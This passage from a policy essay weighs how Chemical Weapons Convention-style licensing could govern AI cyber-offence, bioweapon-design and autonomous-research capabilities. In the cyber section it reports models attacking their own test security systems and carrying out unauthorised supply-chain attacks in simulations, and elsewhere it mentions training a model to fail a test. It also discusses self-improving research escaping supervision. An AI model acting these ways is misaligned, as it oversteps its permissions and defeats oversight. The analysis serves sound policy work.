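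Negotiators dropped a definition based on toxicity in the 1980s, and agreeing on how to measure it would still be difficult. Costanzi and Koblentz note that computer studies conflicted with Mirzayanov's account of how toxic the Novichok agents are, even though people have made those chemicals. Predictions for thousands of molecules that no one has made would be less reliable. A rule based on effects could also catch useful products, since some pesticides and Alzheimer's drugs act on the same enzyme as nerve agents. Jogalekar's idea makes more sense as a way to choose which chemicals experts should study than as a legal definition.

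A working group of 15 experts appointed by the OPCW studied AI during 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026) concludes that AI tools can reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals or plan how to make them. Some companies offer such tools with little or no checking of users. Others run automated laboratories that customers control over the internet, so a person could design a chemical in one country and have machines make it in another. The experts warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then reveal only part of what is happening, and that signs of misuse may appear first in computer records.

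None of the 16 recommendations would change the schedules. Several concern the companies that provide AI tools:

- The Secretariat should keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools open to anyone without checks.
- It should develop a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, to help governments recognise misuse.
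- It should hire AI specialists and work with developers, chemists and scientific journals.

The group also recommends that the OPCW use AI to explore chemicals related to known weapons agents. Thousands of them may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and identifying them early would help laboratories prepare to detect them. The results would be just as useful to a weapons programme, so the OPCW would have to guard them at least as carefully as its most sensitive declarations.

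The group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thinks the organisation could help write certification standards. Companies can therefore ignore most of the advice about user checks. Developers of open-source tools couldn't follow all of it anyway, because they can't see what users do with the tools on their own computers.

Finding out which new chemicals people might really make, and preparing for them, is more useful than adding predicted molecules to the schedules one by one. Those additions would achieve little, because inspectors have no reason to look for a chemical that nobody has made.

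### New entries on an AI list

An AI list needs more than a general ban on harmful purposes, because developers sometimes discover a dangerous capability only after training a model. If tests suggest that a model has an unlisted capability as dangerous as those on the list, its developer should have to tell the treaty body and handle the model as if the capability were listed until the body decides whether to list it.

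The Convention's timetable is too slow for this decision. A technical body could instead list a capability provisionally and with immediate effect, and the parties would have six months to confirm the entry or let it lapse. American drug law works somewhat like this. The government can put a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, after 30 days' notice, while it considers permanent controls. A provisional listing can do harm if the experts are wrong, so licensed testing and existing defensive work should continue during the six months, as work with Novichok agents did in 2020.

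The entries should describe what a model enables a person to do. An entry naming particular models would be out of date at the next release, much as listing a single chemical leaves out its relatives. An entry tied to one published test would be easy to evade, because a developer could train a model to fail it. The treaty body could publish the general description and keep the test questions secret. A broad entry such as "helps a non-expert make a nerve agent" would also give an attacker no useful information, which would reduce the disclosure problem that kept Novichok agents off the original schedule.

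### How long a restriction can last

How quickly listed capabilities spread depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and estimates of that lag vary. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months, while the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses a more recent estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That gap is only an indirect guide to the open-weight lag, but it is relevant because Chinese companies have published the weights of many of the strongest open models.

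These figures describe general ability, and the lag on a particular skill such as breaking into networks could be longer or shorter. A free model may match a closed one on standard tests but do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks. A licensing office would need its own measurements for each entry on the list.

If free models trail the best models by seven months, the 360-day procedure would be useless for many AI capabilities, because a free model would have the capability about five months before the listing took effect. Even if officials took only three months to list a capability and approve the first hospitals, those hospitals would have only about four months with a better tool than most criminals could get.

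After that, the licence burdens honest users. A hospital would have to name its staff, keep logs and stay within a chip allowance, while an attacker could download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Running a large open-weight model still takes expensive chips, which keeps out some individuals but few organised gangs. The licensed version may still offer advantages, such as access to newer models, but the hospital could have these without restrictions on the old model.

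A ban on publishing the weights of any model with a listed capability would lengthen the lag if the countries with the strongest open-weight developers joined the treaty. The ban would not work forever, because reaching the same capability takes less computing power each year. More organisations would become able to build such a model, including some in countries outside the treaty.

When a capability becomes common, it may have become less dangerous, or it may only have become harder to control. Better patching might make last year's flaw-finding model fairly harmless. But if free models could help a beginner make a nerve agent, the danger would be greater than before, and removing that capability from the list would only acknowledge that the ban had failed. Governments would then have to rely more on controls over ingredients and equipment. In either case, they should keep their bans on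 harmful use, since breaking into a hospital's network is no less harmful when the tools are common.

### Deciding when to stop

Finke reviewed several arms control and environmental treaties and found none that named conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. They mostly set terms for individual states to withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, has no end date and lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

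Finke assumes a treaty that caps training compute and asks what should trigger a higher cap. He judges each option by how accurately it reflects the risk, whether everyone can verify it, how much freedom it leaves to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. He considers accuracy the most important and precedent the least.

| Reason to relax the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
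|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has ended | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state invokes extraordinary events and leaves | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Improved safety is the most accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Companies that would profit from a higher cap would also try to satisfy any measure without reducing the risk. Incident counts are easier to check, but a period with few incidents under strict limits is only weak evidence of what would happen without those limits. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

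Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties hadn't agreed on them by the end of that term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier if extraordinary events occurred, on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice is meant to keep the remaining parties from falling behind an outsider who had just bought enough chips.

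The expiry date is the weakest part of this plan. A government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition and every extension, and developers could spend the fifth year preparing for a race. The parties could set a different default for each capability on a list. Restrictions on flaw-finding tools could expire after a year unless the parties renewed them, while a ban on help with nerve agents would stay until two-thirds of the parties voted to remove it.

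Finke also suggests that capability limits might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they could target the danger directly instead of using compute as a stand-in. This seems right for a capability such as helping to make weapons, whose danger doesn't depend on who else has it. It is less convincing for flaw-finding, where the restriction matters only while defenders are ahead. The rules below cover both kinds of capability.

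| Change | Trigger | Decision | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional entry | Tests show a new capability as dangerous as a listed one | Technical body, with immediate effect | Lapses after six months unless two-thirds of the parties confirm it; existing defensive work continues |
| Relaxation from licence to simple registration | A freely available model does equally well on the body's secret tests and on realistic tasks | Technical body, within 30 days of the result | Parties can reverse the decision by a two-thirds vote |
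| Removal | Registration has served no purpose for a year, and either defences have caught up or control has become impossible | Two-thirds of the parties | Published reasons state which of the two applies; bans on harmful use remain |
| Return to the list | New evidence of serious harm | Same as a provisional entry | Licence holders' old records are kept for two years |

Under this trigger for relaxation, a developer could remove a restriction by publishing weights. The parties would have to punish that release as a violation but still relax the restriction, because keeping hospitals under licence would not undo the release. If the release came from a country outside the treaty, the parties could only adjust the list and help defenders patch their systems.

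## Three AI capabilities taken through the steps

The steps behind the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption lead to quite different answers for three AI capabilities: finding and exploiting software flaws, designing toxic molecules or dangerous germs, and carrying out AI research without human direction. Thousands of organisations, including hospitals, have a good reason to want a flaw-finding model, so licensing rules that suit a few nerve agent laboratories could fail badly for it. Few people need help with nerve agents or dangerous viruses, and most of those who do already answer to a regulator. An automated AI researcher is useful mainly to AI companies, which could use it to build a better automated researcher.

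### Finding and exploiting software flaws

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its models had reached before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
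- It can devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra produced working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. It also got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws while being tested.

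OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests, so an outside result is stronger evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and the models had to take administrative control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The exercise is close to OpenAI's condition about attacks from start to finish, so the models' success supports the designation.

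The result doesn't show that Astra can break into any company. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, cautioning that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The article also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

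Defenders clearly need help finding flaws. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and warned 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours. But 88% of the incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A better tool for finding flaws does little to stop an attacker with a stolen password, so some of those 8,500 organisations would gain more from basic security measures than from a licence.

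AISI's figures allow an estimate of how much use defenders would need. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The example below assumes that a real network takes as much work as Zero Energy.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that need to test their networks | 8,500 | Assumption, borrowed from the number the NCSC warned |
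| Tests for each organisation | 12 a year | Assumption |
| Cost of one test | $168 and 73.1 million tokens | AISI's median |
| All defenders | 102,000 tests, $17 million and 7.5 trillion tokens a year | Arithmetic |
| One defender | 12 tests, about $2,000 and 877 million tokens a year | Arithmetic |
| One successful attack | $168 and 73.1 million tokens | AISI's median |

An allowance that covers one hospital's monthly tests would also cover a dozen attacks on other people's networks. The sixteen-chip allowance worked out earlier would be even looser. Under the same assumptions, those chips could generate 73.1 million tokens in a little over ten hours, and could make nearly 700 attempts if they ran for 80% of the year. A cap on tokens or chips therefore wouldn't stop an attacker.

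A cap on the number of users would do more harm than good. If only 1,000 of the 8,500 organisations could have a licence, the other 7,500 would wait while criminals looked for another model. Strict controls have drawbacks even without a cap. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

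Licensing networks makes more sense. A hospital would prove that it controls its network, and the host would let the model reach nothing else. Token use would still be a useful alarm, and a hospital that used 50 times the expected amount would have to explain why. The host could check ownership automatically in most cases, and the national cyber agency could handle the rest. Each quarter the host would declare the number of networks, tests and refusals. Inspectors would compare a sample of targets with the ownership records.

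The host has to enforce the network boundary because a licence binds the hospital but not the model. The evidence on Astra's behaviour conflicts. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. The results probably differ because the situations did, so a licensing office shouldn't rely on one good score.

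Any restriction would be short-lived. The NCSC, citing AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, expects them to reach Astra's level in cybersecurity during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so that could happen as early as January 2027. A treaty should fully license the few companies that hold the weights, since they run the most dangerous tests, and let defenders register their networks without a limit on numbers. Both rules should lapse after about six months unless AISI or a similar body finds that open-weight models still lag.

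### Toxic molecules and dangerous germs

AI can help with weapons of this kind in two ways. A general chatbot may guide a beginner through work they couldn't otherwise do, and a specialised tool may help a trained scientist design a molecule, protein or genome. A treaty needs separate entries for the two kinds of tool because they and their users have little in common.

The strongest evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five practical tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual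 tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate included no benefit.

Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so novices who learned to use them well would probably score higher.

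These studies are compatible, because a beginner can get the right answer on a screen and still ruin the experiment. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and apparently nobody has published a comparable one with a 2026 model. Lack of practical skill may also become less of an obstacle. The OPCW's expert group on AI found automated laboratories mostly in advanced research settings, but noted that commercial equipment is making them easier to operate. The trial is a reason to doubt that chatbots were turning beginners into weapons makers in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about a beginner with a current model and an automated laboratory.

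Governments already know most of the people with a legitimate need. American organisations that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, and the FBI checks the staff who will have access. Somewhat more than 200 organisations are registered, and Britain has 11 civilian licence holders for Schedule 1 chemicals. A regulator could add permission to use a restricted AI tool to an existing registration, after asking what the laboratory could not do with ordinary tools.

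Specialised design tools are harder to restrict because thousands of scientists use them to develop medicines. Under proposals for managed access, which groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative have promoted, the developer would assess what a tool can do before release and match the checks on users to the danger. Anyone could download a harmless tool, but a riskier one would stay on the developer's computers, where scientists could use it after proving their identity and employer. For the most dangerous functions, a scientist would also need an approved project, and the developer would keep records of use.

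Biologists have worked under similar rules for years. A scientist who wants to study certain collections of human genetic data applies to the US National Institutes of Health with a description of the project, and a committee decides whether the data suit it. Approval covers that project for a limited time. The rules exist to protect patients' privacy, but universities already have staff who handle such applications.

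Developers can also restrict the training data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2, a model for analysing and generating DNA sequences that it released in 2025. The model therefore performs poorly on those viruses, but its weights are public, so someone who has the missing data could train it further. Leaving data out gives much better protection when the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights private.

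A threshold based on training compute would miss many of these tools. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that such thresholds miss harmful systems and catch harmless ones. They cite the Ukrainian army, which uses modest hardware to run AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They would define weaponisation partly by what a system can do, so a model that could design a new pathogen would count as weaponised whatever its developer intended. This definition works well for deciding which tools need a licence, but a ban that used it would also forbid a vaccine laboratory's tool, so the treaty would still need a list of permitted purposes.

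The most useful limits would be on the number of named users and on the designs a laboratory may keep. A cap on computing would do little, since one design could be enough to cause harm. Reviewing the users would be manageable. If 230 laboratories each wanted access for four people, and each person took half a day to review, the work would take 460 days, or about two full-time officials. If the 8,500 organisations in the cyber example each applied for four people, the same review would take 17,000 days, or about 77 officials. The numbers of laboratories, users and hours are assumptions, but even with large errors in them, the biological licence would be much easier to run than the cyber one.

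Inspectors could also check physical materials, because a dangerous design does nothing until somebody makes it, which usually means buying ingredients from suppliers. Many companies that make DNA to order already compare orders with known dangerous sequences, though often voluntarily. The regulator could give them the licensed designs in coded form, so that they could recognise a matching order without being able to read the design. A matching order from anyone except the licence holder would then be a warning. Each laboratory would declare its purposes, users and number of retained designs every year, and the treaty body would see only the totals.

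How soon such tools spread depends on how their developers release them. General chatbots may have open-weight rivals within months. University teams often publish the weights of specialised tools on the day of release, so a licence has to be in place before then to have any effect. The chemical model suits future design tools and the strongest hosted chatbots fairly well. For tools that anyone can already download, governments would have to rely on the checks on DNA and ingredients.

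### AI research without human direction

An AI system that chose its own experiments, ran them and used the results to build a stronger successor could make progress faster than people could supervise it. Companies have started to measure how close they are to this. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that the company released in September. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work, so the figure is weak evidence of how much research had no human direction.

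METR, a non-profit research group in California, has checked Anthropic's claims twice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risk from automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and lack of detail in its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

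For a review published in November, METR got much better access, including unreleased test scores and interviews with researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). Allowing for other sources of error widened the range to 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this share was very uncertain. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which is a good reason not to base a licence on staff estimates of their own speed.

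METR acknowledges weaknesses in the November figure. The index behind it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the review harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, although the company also benefits from the secrecy. A treaty inspectorate would need to see the full evidence and keep it confidential.

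A lab could easily satisfy a ban on research "without human direction" by having a manager approve plans without reading them. Drafters could require a person to choose the question, approve the experiments, and review the results before anyone uses them to train another model. Most of the research METR describes would then remain legal. Few projects need to give AI more independence than that. Safety researchers might want an automated colleague to help them keep up, but they can already use AI assistants. The strongest need is for testing, since evaluators have to give a model some independence to find out whether it can do research alone.

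Any amount beyond this would probably be unsafe. A quantity cap assumes that twice the amount does roughly twice the harm, which is not true of a system that improves its successor. Suppose a model takes six months to build the next one, and each generation works 1.5 times as fast as the last. The next step takes four months and the one after that less than three. All the steps together, however many there are, never exceed 18 months. If each generation is only 1.1 times as fast, the limit is five and a half years. These numbers are assumptions, and real research would slow down when it ran out of chips or had to wait for experiments. But they show that the gain from each generation may matter far more than the size of the first licence.

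A threshold based on chips wouldn't work well either. The small experiments that worry Scher, which produced about half the methods behind two leading models, needed only around 10²¹ operations each. Sixteen H100s running at a third of full speed could run one in a little over two days. A cap tight enough to prevent such research would also stop much ordinary university work.

A counterargument for allowing small projects is that, as Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods only prove their worth at large scale. If so, a licensed automated researcher with a few chips could produce ideas but not a much stronger model, as long as other people controlled the large training runs. Nobody has publicly established how much AI research depends on chips. A small allowance might be tolerable if chips are the main limit, but even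 a small one could be dangerous if the main limit is good ideas.

Until researchers have settled this, a treaty should allow only short tests on an isolated network, and should bar developers from using the results in training until an outside reviewer approves it. An international body should grant permission, because a company or its government could gain an advantage from approving its own project. Developers would declare each test in advance, with a research plan. Scher suggests that inspectors register and review such plans, and test new models for improvements that the declared work can't explain. He also points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than a team of scientists, particularly if they run on consumer hardware.

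Nobody knows when this capability will be common. METR saw signs that fully independent AI contributions could soon become more important at Anthropic, and open models, which usually lag by months, might follow. If an open-weight model could do such research, licensing the large companies would no longer contain the capability, and governments could control only large training runs.

### Which capabilities suit the chemical model

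The table gives the most suitable rule for each capability at each step, with a judgement on how well the Convention's approach fits.

| Step | Software flaws | Toxic molecules and germs | AI research without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate need | Thousands of defenders | A few hundred laboratories, mostly regulated already | Testing for the capability |
| Unit to cap | Networks whose owners consent, with no cap on users | Named users and retained designs | Number and length of tests |
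| Sites | Hosts that confine the model to the named network | The developer's computers, plus registered laboratories | An isolated network at each approved tester |
| Licensor | National cyber agency for hosts, simple registration for users | The existing regulator of germs or chemicals | International body |
| Declaration | Quarterly totals of networks and tests | Yearly purposes, users and number of designs | Research plan before each test, results afterwards |
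| Means of checking | Targets compared with ownership records | Designs compared with orders for DNA and ingredients | Resident evaluators and tests for unexplained gains |
| Time until common | Probably during 2027 | Months for chatbots, often immediate for specialised tools | Unknown |
| Verdict | Good fit for companies that hold the weights, poor fit for users | Good fit for hosted and future tools | Poor fit; ban it except for tests |

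The Convention's approach fits best where few people need the capability and a visible step separates the model's answer from the harm. Biological and chemical design meets both conditions, so inspectors can check laboratories, suppliers and orders as well as computer records. Finding software flaws meets neither, since many people need to do it and the model's output may already be a working attack, so a licence mainly gives people time to repair the flaws.

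AI research without human direction also has few legitimate users, but that isn't enough to make it suitable for this kind of licensing. Any improvement it finds could be small enough to email and could make the next system more capable. A drafter who licensed it like a stock of nerve agent would be relying on a limit that the capability can help people get around.
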